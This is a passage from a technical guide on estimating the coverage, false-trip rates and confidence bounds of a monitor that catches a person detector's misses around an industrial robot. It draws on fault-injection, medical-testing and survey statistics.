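where *c* is the coverage within a kind and *s* is that kind's share of all misses. A kind's share of misses depends on how common it is and how often the detector fails on it. If *e* is its share of encounters and *m* is its miss rate, then

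s = e × m ÷ (overall miss rate)

The cell's 10,000 encounters divide as follows:

| Kind | Encounters | Misses | Miss rate | Caught | Coverage | Share of encounters | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,000 | 10 | 0.14% | 10 | 100% | 70% | 8% |
| Partly hidden | 2,000 | 30 | 1.5% | 29 | 97% | 20% | 25% |
| Crouching | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 63 | 79% | 10% | 67% |
| All | 10,000 | 120 | 1.2% | 102 | 85% | 100% | 100% |

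Weighting by misses gives the correct figure, (10/120 × 100%) + (30/120 × 96.7%) + (80/120 × 78.75%) = 85%. Weighting by encounters gives (0.7 × 100%) + (0.2 × 96.7%) + (0.1 × 78.75%) = 97%, which is wrong because these weights reflect what the camera sees on a normal day, mostly people whom the detector almost never misses. Pooling induced misses without weights is also wrong. If the engineers provoked 100 misses of each kind and the monitor caught 100, 97 and 79 of them, the pooled figure would be 276/300, or 92%.

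Popov and Strigini warn against weighting by how often each class of situation arises, and derive the size of the error. Treating each kind in the table as one situation, their formula becomes

uncaught-miss rate = M × (1 − C) − cov(m, c)

*M* is the overall miss rate, 1.2%, and *C* is the coverage weighted by encounters, 97.2%. The covariance is the average of *m × c* over encounters, minus *M × C*. It is negative when the monitor does worse on the kinds that the detector misses more often. In the cell it is 1.02% − 1.1665%, or −0.1465%. Per 10,000 encounters, the first term of the formula gives 3.35 uncaught misses and subtracting the negative covariance adds 14.65, for a total of 18. Someone who relied on the 97% would expect only about 3.

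The error could have the opposite sign if the monitor does best where the detector does worst. Popov and Strigini point out that the sign isn't known in advance, so weighting by encounters can't even serve as a cautious estimate.

The same principle works for hardware, though only roughly. In *Considering Workload Input Variations in Error Coverage Estimation*, Folkesson and Karlsson flipped bits in a space processor while it sorted seven numbers. They tried 25 starting orders, with 4,000 faults each. The share of faults that led to an undetected wrong result ranged from 7.80% to 13.67%, depending on the order. To predict this share for a new order, they measured it for each block of the program and weighted the blocks by the share of faults that took effect in each. The predictions separated orders with high, medium and low coverage, but individual values were not very accurate. Coverage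 was evidently not quite constant within a block, and it may vary more within "crouching", which is a much looser category than a block of code.

### Estimating each kind's share of misses

The simplest way to estimate the shares is to sort the natural misses by kind, which gives 10, 30 and 80 out of 120 in the cell. The engineers should do this without looking at whether the monitor caught each miss. The shares don't have to be exact if the kinds have similar coverage. Moving 10 percentage points of the misses from crouching (79% coverage) to partly hidden (97%) would raise overall coverage by 10% of the difference, or about 2 points.

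If natural misses are too few to sort, the engineers can estimate *e* from all the encounters in the reference record and *m* from staged encounters. This also assumes that the detector misses actors as often as it misses workers.

Borrowing shares from another site is riskier. In the data that Agarwal and colleagues studied, kneeling, squatting and deeply bent people made up 0.95% of the examples from the company's own cameras and 10.52% of those from outside construction images. Suppose crouching made up 1% of the cell's encounters instead of 10%, and ordinary encounters made up the difference. If the miss rate and coverage for each kind stayed the same, there would be about 49 misses per 10,000 encounters, and overall coverage would be about 95%.

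Automatic filtering can also distort the shares. Agarwal and colleagues used software that discards people whose joints it can't locate confidently. By four checks, low poses passed this filter 0.26 to 0.66 times as often as other poses. If such a filter removed half of the cell's crouching misses and no others, coverage would appear to be 88%. Their data also included only people whom a detector had already found, so it can't show how missed people are distributed.

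### Checking that induced and natural misses behave alike

Suppose the engineers stage 5,000 crouching encounters, the detector misses the actor in 400 of them, and the monitor catches 330 of those misses, or 82.5%. For natural misses, the monitor catches 63 of 80, or 79%. The difference is not significant on a standard test, but that is weak evidence that the two rates are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6 points lower for staged misses than for natural ones to 13 points higher. Crouching accounts for two thirds of all misses, so an error of 13 points would shift overall coverage by about 9 points.

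It is better to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and to use the staged figure only if the whole interval lies within that limit. With 80 natural misses, the interval will often be too wide, and the engineers then need a separate argument that staging makes no difference to this monitor.

Matched pairs of real and artificial images make the comparison more sensitive. In *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024) made artificial versions of 90 real street images and counted the nearby objects that a detector found in one version but missed in the other. For one detector and one style of image, adjusting contrast, brightness and sharpness reduced this count from 123 to 105. The best settings differed between detectors, so a simulator that suits one detector may not suit another.

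For the cell, actors could re-create each of the 80 natural crouching misses in the same place, pose and light. Suppose the detector misses the actor in 60 of these replicas. The monitor gives the same result for the replica and the original in 48 cases, catches only the staged miss in 10, and catches only the natural one in 2. If staging made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4% of the time (McNemar's test). The staged misses are therefore probably easier to catch, and using them would overstate coverage.

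Comparing the monitor's scores as well as its alarms would reveal smaller differences between staged and natural misses. A staged miss that scores far above the alarm threshold and a natural one that barely crosses it both count as catches, but the gap suggests that the monitor is responding to different things. Cheng and colleagues suggest a t-test or a rank-based U-test for comparing sets of synthetic images, and either would suit the scores. Repeated takes with one actor are not independent, so the analysis should treat each session as a group.

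### When to report the kinds separately

A single weighted figure is appropriate if the shares come from the same cell and are unlikely to change. A manufacturer that sells a monitor to many sites can't know the shares at each one, so it should publish the coverage for each kind of miss and let customers apply their own shares. *AegisBench* also recommends reporting by condition, for detectors in disaster response. Conditions can matter a great deal. For example, the monitor by Zimmermann and colleagues did much worse in bad weather than on ordinary photographs.

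Separate figures also show who bears the risk, which the overall coverage of 85% does not. Of the cell's 18 uncaught misses in 10,000 encounters, 17 are among the 1,000 crouching encounters. A maintenance technician who crouches on every visit faces an uncaught miss in 1.7% of encounters, more than nine times the average of 0.18%.

If the shares are unknown, the engineers can quote the coverage for the worst kind, crouching, which is 79%. No mixture of the three kinds can have lower coverage than that, as long as coverage within each kind stays the same. Agnihotri and colleagues provide some support for looking at the worst case. They found that a network's worst result on any artificial corruption predicted its performance in real conditions slightly better than its average result did.

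The kind of miss with the lowest measured coverage isn't always the kind with the lowest true coverage, though. Catching ten out of ten ordinary misses is weak evidence that the monitor catches all of them. Cukier, Powell and Arlat (1999), in *Coverage estimation methods for stratified fault-injection*, discuss how to put confidence limits on a figure that combines several kinds. Some natural misses will fit none of the planned kinds. They need a row of their own, and if there are too few to measure their coverage, the cautious choice is to count that coverage as zero. If such misses made up 5% of the total and coverage of the rest stayed at 85%, overall coverage would fall to about 81%.

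## Setting the alarm threshold at a fixed false-trip rate

The palletising cell's coverage of 85% holds at one alarm threshold. A lower threshold could catch more of the misses but would also cause more false trips, so the coverage figure is meaningful only alongside the false-trip rate at the same threshold.

It is therefore best to fix the false-trip rate first. The engineers decide how many false trips per hour or shift are acceptable in the cell, convert that limit into the monitor's unit, and choose a threshold that meets it on footage set aside for the purpose. They then run the monitor on the test recording with the threshold unchanged and measure both coverage and the false-trip rate.

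### From a trip budget to a per-frame rate

The acceptable false-trip rate depends mostly on how much each false trip disrupts work. If each one stops the arm for two minutes, one per eight-hour shift takes up 0.4% of working time and one per hour takes up 3.3%.

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) derive a limit of this kind on false alarms for simulated robot arms. An alarm makes the arm restart its task, which saves time if the attempt was going to fail and wastes time otherwise. In their two main test conditions, 11% and 14% of attempts failed. Even a monitor that recognised every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if it raised false alarms on more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful attempts. For one real monitor, the limit was 1.0%, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25%.

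The cell has no such break-even point, because its monitor is meant to prevent injuries. If coverage within the budget is too low, the engineers need a better monitor, a better detector or a slower arm. If they instead allow more false trips than production can tolerate, somebody will probably switch the monitor off.

A monitor that scores 10 frames a second scores 36,000 an hour. A false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, which is common in research papers, flags 1,800 of them, or one every two seconds on average. An eight-hour shift has 288,000 frames, so allowing one false alarm per shift requires a rate of 1/288,000, or about 3.5 per million. The 5% rate is about 14,000 times that. *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (Adnan, 2013) describes a similar rate of alarms during the 1994 accident at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, where operators received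 one every two to three seconds and found it almost impossible to react.

A small false-alarm percentage can be misleading. Buerkle and colleagues call the false-alarm rate of their plausibility checks "negligibly low" because it stayed below 0.5%. If that rate is per frame, the checks could still falsely flag up to 180 frames an hour at 10 frames a second.

To convert the budget to a rate per encounter, the engineers need to know how often people enter the zone. One false trip per shift is one in 40 encounters if 40 people enter, and one in 400 if 400 do. An hourly rate is easier to use because it also covers trips in an empty zone, but the engineers should divide by the hours the robot was running, since an alarm can't trip a robot that is already stopped.

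They also have to check which trips were false. With 400 encounters a shift, the cell's miss rate of 1.2% would produce about five dangerous misses, so most of the monitor's alarms might be justified. Reviewing only the alarms is enough to identify false trips, but not to measure coverage. Some alarms will coincide with a miss that was too short or too far away to be dangerous. These are neither catches nor false trips, but they still stop the robot, so they need their own line in the production budget.

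### Requiring several alarms in a row

Many monitors trip only after several flagged frames in a row. Adnan analyses this rule, known in process plants as an on-delay timer. If each normal frame independently has a probability *p* of being flagged and the rule requires *n* flagged frames in a row, the monitor is in alarm for a fraction *pⁿ* of normal frames. With *p* = 5%, requiring three flagged frames instead of one cuts that fraction from 5% to 0.0125%.

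Requiring three flagged frames in a row also reduces the time in alarm during a miss. If the monitor flags 80% of the frames in a miss, it is in alarm for 0.8³, or 51%, of them. The fraction of misses caught can fall much less, because one alarm before the deadline is enough to catch a miss. The table assumes 10 frames a second, independent frames and a deadline 12 frames after the miss begins, which matches the 1.2 seconds in the earlier example.

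| Flagged frames needed in a row | False trips per hour, if 5% of normal frames are flagged | Misses caught in time, if 80% of their frames are flagged | Misses caught in time, if 50% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,700 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 98% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 74% | 14% |

Real frames are correlated, so the gain is usually smaller. A reflection that lasts two seconds produces 20 flagged frames in a row and satisfies all three rules. *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) shows how strongly false alarms can cluster. One volunteer's phone raised 304 false alarms in 57 hours, but merging those close together with a 30-minute timeout left only 20. For another volunteer, 1,197 false alarms in 13.5 hours were reduced to 14.

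Hospital alarms often last a long time too. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites data from 6,701 trauma patients in which waiting two seconds before sounding an alarm would have removed 25% of the alarms, and waiting five seconds would have removed 49%. About half evidently lasted longer than five seconds, which is enough time for a robot to hit someone.

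The engineers therefore can't predict the rule's behavior from per-frame rates and have to measure by event. Dumitru and Spînu (2026), in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance*, did this for a fire and smoke detector by counting video clips. When a single flagged frame counted as an alarm, the detector raised alarms in all 24 clips with fire or smoke and in 13 of the 25 without. With extra filters and confirmation over several frames, it raised alarms in 23 of the 24 and in 1 of the 25. However, the confirmation took time. In a separate test of the whole system, the fire alarm came after 1.9 seconds and the weapon alarm after 3.2. Both would have missed a 1.2-second deadline, so in the cell they would count as uncaught misses.

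Averaging the scores of several frames involves the same trade-off. In one of Adnan's simulations, with one reading per second, averaging two readings gave false-alarm and missed-alarm rates of 7.9% each and an expected delay of 1.3 seconds. Averaging eight readings cut both rates to 0.3% but raised the delay to 3.1 seconds.

For the cell, a false trip should begin when an alarm stops or slows the running robot and end when the robot resumes normal operation. Any further alarms before then count as part of the same trip. The number of consecutive frames required for an alarm is part of the operating point, so the engineers need to freeze it together with the threshold.

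### Choosing the threshold on separate footage

If the engineers chose the threshold on the test recording, they could pick whichever value happened to suit those 120 misses. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, object to a similar practice in OOD benchmarks, which often set a different threshold for each test dataset. A deployed monitor has only one threshold, so they recommend choosing it on ordinary images or a separate validation set and keeping it for every test.

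Their own example shows that fixing the false-alarm rate doesn't fix the share of positives caught. They set two OOD methods, ODIN and SNGP, to flag 5% of ordinary images. ODIN missed 4% of the unusual images in one collection, 11% in another and 51% in a third, while SNGP missed 14%, 5% and 5%. When they instead chose the thresholds on a fourth collection of unusual images, the false-alarm rates were 20% and 16%. Setting the threshold on normal footage seems better for the cell, because the engineers can then control the false-trip rate directly.

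Even then, the rate in service will differ from the rate in the footage. If 10 of 1,000 independent normal samples exceed the threshold, the observed rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With 100 exceedances in 10,000 samples, it would run from 0.8% to 1.2%. Consecutive video frames aren't independent, so counting trips is safer than counting frames. If 25 shifts of footage contain 25 false trips at the chosen threshold, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.65 to 1.5 per shift.

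Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose their thresholds on validation data to give false alarms on 5% of successful attempts. On held-out data, one simple monitor had rates of 7.25% and 7.04% with two different control programs. A learned monitor averaged 26.5% over three training runs. It was tested on tasks held out from its training, which may explain much of the gap. (Moving a threshold to new conditions is a problem of its own.)

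### Intervals from medical testing

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose a cut-off for a blood test or a skin examination. They often want to know the test's sensitivity, the share of ill patients it identifies, at a specificity of 90%, which means false alarms for 10% of healthy patients. Sensitivity corresponds to coverage. The cut-off comes from a sample of healthy patients, so it has a random error, and Zhou and Qin (2003), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity*, explain that treating it as exact makes the interval too narrow. In the terms used here, the approximate formula they give is

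(standard error)² = c(1 − c)/m + s² × f(1 − f)/n

where *c* is the coverage, *m* the number of misses, *f* the intended false-alarm rate and *n* the number of normal samples used to set the threshold. The slope *s* is the number of percentage points by which coverage rises when the false-alarm rate rises by one point.

With the cell's 120 misses and 85% coverage, the first term alone gives a standard error of 3.3 points. If the engineers set the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on 1,000 independent normal samples, and the curve's slope there is 10, the second term is nearly as large as the first and raises the standard error to 4.5 points. The effect is largest where the curve is steep, usually at the low false-alarm rates a robot needs.

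The slope is hard to estimate from small samples, so Zhou and Qin use a bootstrap instead. They resample the ill and healthy patients separately, with replacement, keeping each group the same size. They then recompute the cut-off from the new healthy sample and the sensitivity from the new ill one. After 500 repetitions, the spread of the results gives the standard error. They also add about two successes and two failures to each count, which improves intervals for small samples.

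In one example, Zhou and Qin analyze a skin examination for melanoma, tested on 21 patients with the disease and 51 without. At a specificity of 90%, the estimated sensitivity was 71%. Their preferred interval ran from 29% to 93%, while an older bootstrap method gave an interval from 100% to 100%, which doesn't contain the estimate. Zhou and Qin say their interval is still unsatisfactory for small samples when the true sensitivity is 95% or more, a range that safety engineers may well want to claim. Huang, Parakati and colleagues (2023) have since proposed another interval for the same problem.

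The cell's engineers can avoid all this by freezing the threshold before they run the test. The threshold is then a constant, whatever error went into choosing it, so coverage is an ordinary proportion with an ordinary confidence bound. The engineers can report the coverage and the false-trip rate they measured at this threshold, each with its own bound, but they can no longer claim a coverage "at exactly one false trip per shift". If the false-trip rate exceeds the budget, they have to adjust the threshold and test again on new footage.

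### What random alarms would catch

A monitor that raises alarms at random can have high coverage if it raises enough of them. Suppose it flags each frame with a probability of 5%, independently of all other frames. The chance that it flags none of the 30 frames in a three-second miss is 0.95³⁰, or 21.5%. It therefore touches

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 78.5%

of such misses without using the camera at all. If the cell's 85% had been measured at this setting on misses of this length, it would be only 6.5 points better than chance.

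The baseline is lower if only early alarms count. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a scoring rule that credits an alarm only within the first *k* steps of an event. With a limit of 12 frames, the random monitor would catch 46% of failures. If an alarm instead required three flagged frames in a row, the random monitor would catch about 0.3% of failures over the full 30 frames.

The 78.5% also assumes that alarms in different frames are independent. If the same 5% of frames came in bursts of 30, random bursts would overlap only about 10% of the misses. Instead of relying on the formula, engineers should therefore compare the real monitor with a random one that has the same false-trip rate and burst lengths. They can simulate one by shifting the real monitor's alarm log against the footage by a random number of minutes and recounting the catches. If the real monitor raises more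 alarms whenever somebody is present, swapping alarm logs between encounters is a stricter control.

Researchers who study anomalies in sensor data learned to use such controls after a common scoring rule gave misleading results. Under that rule, a detector that flagged any moment of an event got credit for the whole event. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed that this could make random scores look state-of-the-art.

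The engineers should run the random control many times and report the average. In Lyu (2026), *Did We Actually Fix It?*, a single random detector came within 10% of the best real detector's AUROC on 4% of 250 data series, while the best of 41 random attempts did so on 60%. The same applies to the real monitor, since a developer who trains it 20 times and reports the best run also benefits from luck.

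Doing better than random alarms is weak evidence that a monitor works. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared the cost of acting on a monitor's alarms with the cost of acting on random alarms at the same rate. The real monitors did better than random in 5 of 15 comparisons, but a monitor with deliberately inverted scores did better in all 4 of its comparisons. In one condition, a rule that stopped each attempt after a fixed time also had a lower cost than a real monitor. A trivial rule, such as raising an alarm whenever something moves in the zone and the detector reports nobody, would be a sensible second control in the cell.

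Chance matters much less when the threshold allows few false trips. One random two-minute stop per shift would catch only about 0.4% of misses, so chance could not explain 85% coverage at that rate.

### A lidar monitor at five thresholds

Few papers report how the false-alarm rate changes with the share of misses caught. The October 2026 study by Yatbaz and colleagues does so for a lidar monitor that checks whether the detector has missed road users ahead of a car. The monitor summarises the activations in two blocks of the detector with five statistics per channel, including the mean and maximum. A small network uses these summaries from four frames, covering 1.5 seconds, to estimate the probability of a miss in the latest frame.

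The data come from nuScenes, a collection of 20-second driving scenes with two annotated frames per second. The researchers trained the monitor on 560 scenes, tuned it on another 140 and tested it on 150 more. The test scenes contain 6,019 frames, and 918 of them (15%) have a miss. AUROC averaged 0.704 over three training runs. The last three columns below are calculated from the reported rates and frame counts.

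| Frames with a miss caught | False-alarm rate on normal frames | Misses caught, of 918 | Normal frames flagged, of 5,101 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.239 | 459 | 1,219 | 27% |
| 80% | 0.502 | 734 | 2,561 | 22% |
| 90% | 0.642 | 826 | 3,275 | 20% |
| 95% | 0.759 | 872 | 3,872 | 18% |

Random alarms would be correct 15% of the time. At 99%, every version of the monitor flagged 92% to 95% of normal frames, so it could barely tell the two groups apart.

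This monitor can catch 90% of the frames with a miss, but at that setting it also raises an alarm on nearly two thirds of the frames without one, so a robot that stopped for each alarm would hardly move. The paper gives no figure for low false-alarm rates, but the table can be used to estimate an upper limit. If the curve flattens steadily as the false-alarm rate rises, as such curves usually do, extending the line through the 50% and 80% points back to a false-alarm rate of 1% shows that the monitor could catch at most about 24% of the frames with a miss at that rate. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is far above the cell's budget.

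These results are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the test data. They did report results for one threshold fixed in advance, a predicted probability of 0.5. At that threshold, the monitor caught 66% of frames with a miss at a false-alarm rate of 37%, but both figures varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A manufacturer would therefore have to measure both rates on the exact trained copy of the monitor that it ships.

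The study covers lidar and all kinds of road users, so a camera monitor for people won't necessarily do as badly. It also counts each frame separately, whereas a monitor has several chances to catch a miss that lasts several frames. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest using their monitor to support other evidence, not as a standalone alarm.

### Two opposite meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

The 0.759 in the table is an FPR@95, the false positive rate (FPR) at a true positive rate (TPR) of 95%. Misses are the positive class for that figure, but ordinary images are the positive class in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, and in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that some papers don't state which class is positive. According to *Robust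 Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023), papers that cite one another switch between the two conventions without saying so.

Suppose a data sheet for the cell's monitor gives an FPR of 20% at 95% TPR.

| Positive class | Misses caught | False alarms on normal frames | Flagged normal frames per hour, at 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous misses | 95% | 20% | 7,200 |
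| Normal frames | 80% | 5% | 1,800 |

A buyer can't tell from the number alone which definition was used, since random alarms score 95% under both. The buyer has to ask in words for two separate rates: the share of misses that raise an alarm and the share of normal frames that do.

### How many hours a trip budget needs

After freezing the threshold, the engineers have to show that the false-trip rate is within budget. Suppose they run the monitor for 24 hours and see no false trips. If the true rate were one per eight hours, they would expect three in that time, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%. This run therefore supports a claim of at most one false trip per eight hours at 95% confidence, but not a lower rate. To claim at most one per 40-hour week, they would need 120 hours without a false trip.

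A few false trips don't rule out the claim, but they make the test longer. These are the hours needed to support the same limit of one per eight hours:

| False trips seen | Hours of running needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 24 |
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 51 |
| 5 | 85 |
| 10 | 136 |
| 16 | 195 |

A monitor whose true rate is exactly on budget will almost always fail such a test, so the engineers should choose a threshold that keeps the true rate below budget. At half the budgeted rate, the monitor would have a 22% chance of running for 24 hours without a false trip. It would pass a 200-hour test, which allows 16 false trips, about 87% of the time.

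The calculation assumes that false trips occur independently and at a constant rate. Merging bursts into single trips removes most of the dependence, but the rate may still vary with the time of day. If low sun through a window causes most of the false trips, 24 hours of data collected over three night shifts will contain none of those trips.

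## Confidence bounds and the number of misses needed

The palletising cell's monitor caught 102 of 120 dangerous misses, or 85%. The next 120 misses in the same cell might give 98 caught or 107, so 85% is only an estimate of the true coverage. The safety case therefore needs a lower confidence bound on the true coverage. At the usual 95% confidence level, a valid method puts this bound above the true coverage in at most 5% of tests.

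The distance between the estimate and the bound depends mainly on the number of misses. The other 9,880 encounters in the recording contain no dangerous miss, so they provide no information about how the monitor responds to one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) applies the same rule to text classifiers, where the sample size for recall is the number of texts that people have labelled positive, not the total number labelled.

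The misses also have to be independent, meaning that the result for one doesn't help predict the result for another. If the detector fails to detect a kneeling worker for 910 frames in a row, that counts as a single miss.

### When the monitor catches every miss

If true coverage is *c*, the chance of catching *n* independent misses in a row is *cⁿ*. The 95% lower bound is the coverage at which that chance is exactly 5%:

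cⁿ = 0.05, so c = 0.05^(1/n)

The monitor caught all ten misses of people in the cell's "ordinary" category. Since 0.05^(1/10) is 0.74, a monitor with 74% coverage would catch all ten only 5% of the time, and one with lower coverage would do so even less often. The data therefore support only the claim, at 95% confidence, that coverage for ordinary misses is above 74%.

Solving for *n* gives the number of misses needed for a given claim, n = ln 0.05 / ln c. A 90% claim needs 29 misses (28.4, rounded up). Dividing 3 by the share of uncaught misses to be ruled out gives a good approximation, so ruling out 1% takes about 300. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It reaches the same figure for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models, which need 299 clean trials to keep the chance of wrongly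 certifying a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%.

### When some misses go uncaught

Clopper and Pearson published the general method in 1934. Suppose the monitor catches *x* of *n* misses. The lower bound is the coverage *c* at which a result that good or better would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, k) cᵏ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed from k = x to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* misses out of *n*. When *x* equals *n*, only one term remains and the equation becomes cⁿ = 0.05 again. For any *x* from 1 to *n*, a spreadsheet can solve for *c* with the inverse beta function, BETA.INV(0.05, x, n − x + 1).

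These are the numbers of misses needed at 95% confidence, for the three levels at which ISO 13849-1 divides diagnostic coverage:

| Coverage to be claimed | None uncaught | One uncaught | Two uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The method gives a lower bound of 78.6% for the cell, so the 120 misses support a claim of 60% coverage but not 90%. With 18 misses uncaught, a 90% claim would have needed about 260 misses in total. If true coverage is close to 85%, collecting more misses will only move the bound closer to 85%, so the engineers will have to improve the monitor before they can claim 90%.

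The smallest number in each row is also a risky choice. A monitor with a true coverage of 95% exceeds a 90% claim, but it has only a 23% chance of catching 29 misses in a row. Its chance of passing rises to 41% if the test uses 61 misses and allows two to go uncaught. An 80% chance would require about 180 misses, with up to 11 allowed to go uncaught.

Testers have to set the number of misses before the test. If they aim for 299 but extend the test to 473 after one uncaught miss and to 628 after a second, a monitor with a coverage of exactly 99% will pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

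### Shortcuts that fail near 100%

Many papers use a simpler formula that subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimate, assuming the possible results follow a bell curve. If a monitor catches 19 of 20 misses, this formula gives a lower bound of 87%, while the exact bound is 78%. If it catches 20 of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the formula gives a lower bound of 100%.

Anglin simulated the two-sided version of this formula. With a true recall of 95%, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 66% of the time with 20 positive cases, and only 40% with 10. (Statisticians call this percentage the interval's "coverage", a separate meaning of the word.) Exact intervals always contained the true value at least 95% of the time. They are somewhat wider than necessary, and *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) calculates how many extra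 samples they require. Anglin slightly prefers an approximate method that adds two successes and two failures to the data before using the simple formula. For a safety case, exact intervals seem worth the few extra misses they require, because they guarantee at least 95% coverage.

A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so its lower end is a 97.5% lower bound. For the cell, that lower end is about 77%. A safety case usually needs only a lower bound, but it should specify whether the confidence level of that bound is 95% or 97.5%.

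Published coverage figures often have no confidence bound. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in simulated drives. The detector failed in 31 of 100 difficult drives, and the monitor raised an alarm in 29 of those 31. They report this as a detection rate of 93.5%, without a bound. The exact lower bound is 81%, so the test doesn't support a claim of 90%. Supporting that claim with two uncaught failures would have required 61 detector failures in total. They did calculate an exact interval for false alarms. The monitor raised none in 100 ordinary drives, which gave an upper bound of 3.6% on the true rate. Another reason for caution about the 93.5% is that Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks. Confidence bounds don't account for this kind of problem or for errors in the reference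 record.

### How long the recording takes

A better detector makes coverage harder to measure because it produces fewer misses. Suppose a cell has 200 encounters a day. A detector that misses one person in 1,000 encounters yields one dangerous miss every five days, so collecting 299 misses takes 1,495 days, or about four years. The table shows how long it takes to collect enough misses if the monitor catches all of them.

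| Miss rate per encounter | 29 misses (90% claim) | 299 misses (99% claim) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, as in the palletising cell | 12 days | 4 months |
| 0.1% | 5 months | 4 years |
| 0.01% | 4 years | 41 years |

These times assume that the cell runs every day of the year. One uncaught miss would increase the time needed for a 99% claim at a 0.1% miss rate from four years to six and a half, even if the engineers had planned for it. Someone will probably update the detector before then.

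Several identical cells could split the testing, although their sites may differ. Kaur's conclusion about rare harms also applies here. Below a certain rate, which can be calculated in advance, a larger test of the same kind isn't feasible, and the claim has to rest on other evidence. For a monitor, the main candidate for that evidence is induced misses.

### Correlated frames

Counting missed frames instead of encounters gives a larger sample, but frames from the same encounter are not independent. They show the same person in much the same pose, and the monitor tends to flag either most of them or hardly any. Suppose a recording contains 40 encounters with a miss, each with 15 missed frames, and the monitor raises an alarm in 540 of the 600. Treating the frames as independent gives a lower bound of about 88% on the fraction caught, which is too high.

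Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of frames per encounter and ρ (rho) is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation that comes from differences between encounters. It ranges from 0, when the frames are independent, to 1, when all frames in an encounter have the same result. The effective sample size is the number of frames divided by the design effect.

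With a ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 14 × 0.8 = 12.2, so the 600 frames are equivalent to about 49 independent misses. With 49 misses and the same 90% caught, the exact method gives a bound of about 80%, down from about 88%. Even a ρ of 0.1 would reduce the 600 frames to the equivalent of 250 independent misses.

Graubard and Korn (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, proposed using exact intervals in this way for health surveys, which also have clusters and weights. Anglin found that when each person contributed about 30 texts and ρ was about 0.11, a 95% interval that ignored the clustering contained the true value only about 65% of the time. An interval that corrected for both the clustering and the small number of people contained it about 95% of the time. Kaur considers an effective sample size a heuristic and prefers a beta-binomial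 model, in which each cluster's success rate is drawn from a beta distribution.

The correction fails when the monitor flags every frame, because ρ cannot be estimated without variation. In *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, Parker, Talih and Malec (2017) tell US health statisticians to use the uncorrected sample size in such cases and send the estimate for review. In the example, 600 frames out of 600 would give a lower bound of 99.5%, but the only defensible bound for a safety claim is the 92.8% given by 40 encounters out of 40.

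### Counting or resampling whole encounters

The simplest solution is to count encounters from the start, which avoids having to estimate ρ. If the monitor catches 36 of the 40 encounters in time, the exact lower bound is about 79%.

Encounters can also be correlated. Suppose twelve workers account for the cell's 120 misses, ten each, and the monitor catches a larger share of misses for some workers than for others, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is then 1.9, so the 120 misses carry about as much information as 63 independent ones, and the bound falls from 78.6% to about 76%. Whether the engineers need this correction depends on what they claim. Anglin asks whether the people in the data are the whole group or a sample from a larger one. Differences between the twelve workers matter much less if the same twelve will always use the cell than if the claim also covers new staff, because the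 twelve are then a small sample.

Misses from new people therefore narrow the confidence bounds more than extra misses from the same people. In Anglin's calculation for a metric of 90% and a ρ of 0.1, 400 labelled cases give a margin of ±4.3 points if each person contributes 10 cases, and ±9.3 points if each contributes 50.

Bootstrapping avoids the need to estimate ρ. The engineers resample whole encounters, recalculate coverage each time, and take the value that 95% of the results exceed as the lower bound. If misses on the same day or of the same worker are alike, they resample whole days or workers instead. Resampling individual frames would repeat the error of treating them as independent.

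A plain bootstrap also fails when the catch rate is near 100%. If the monitor caught every miss, every resample has a catch rate of 100%, so the bound is 100% too. Anglin's remedy adds one made-up person with one success and one failure before resampling. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the resulting 95% intervals contained the true value 94.7% of the time when the resampling also drew texts at random within each person, compared with 91.7% when it kept each person's texts together.

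A handful of days or workers is too few for any of these methods. Parker and colleagues flag an estimate for review when it has fewer than 8 degrees of freedom, which in the simplest case means fewer than nine clusters. With so few clusters, the estimated variance is typically off by half or more.

### Bounds for weighted estimates

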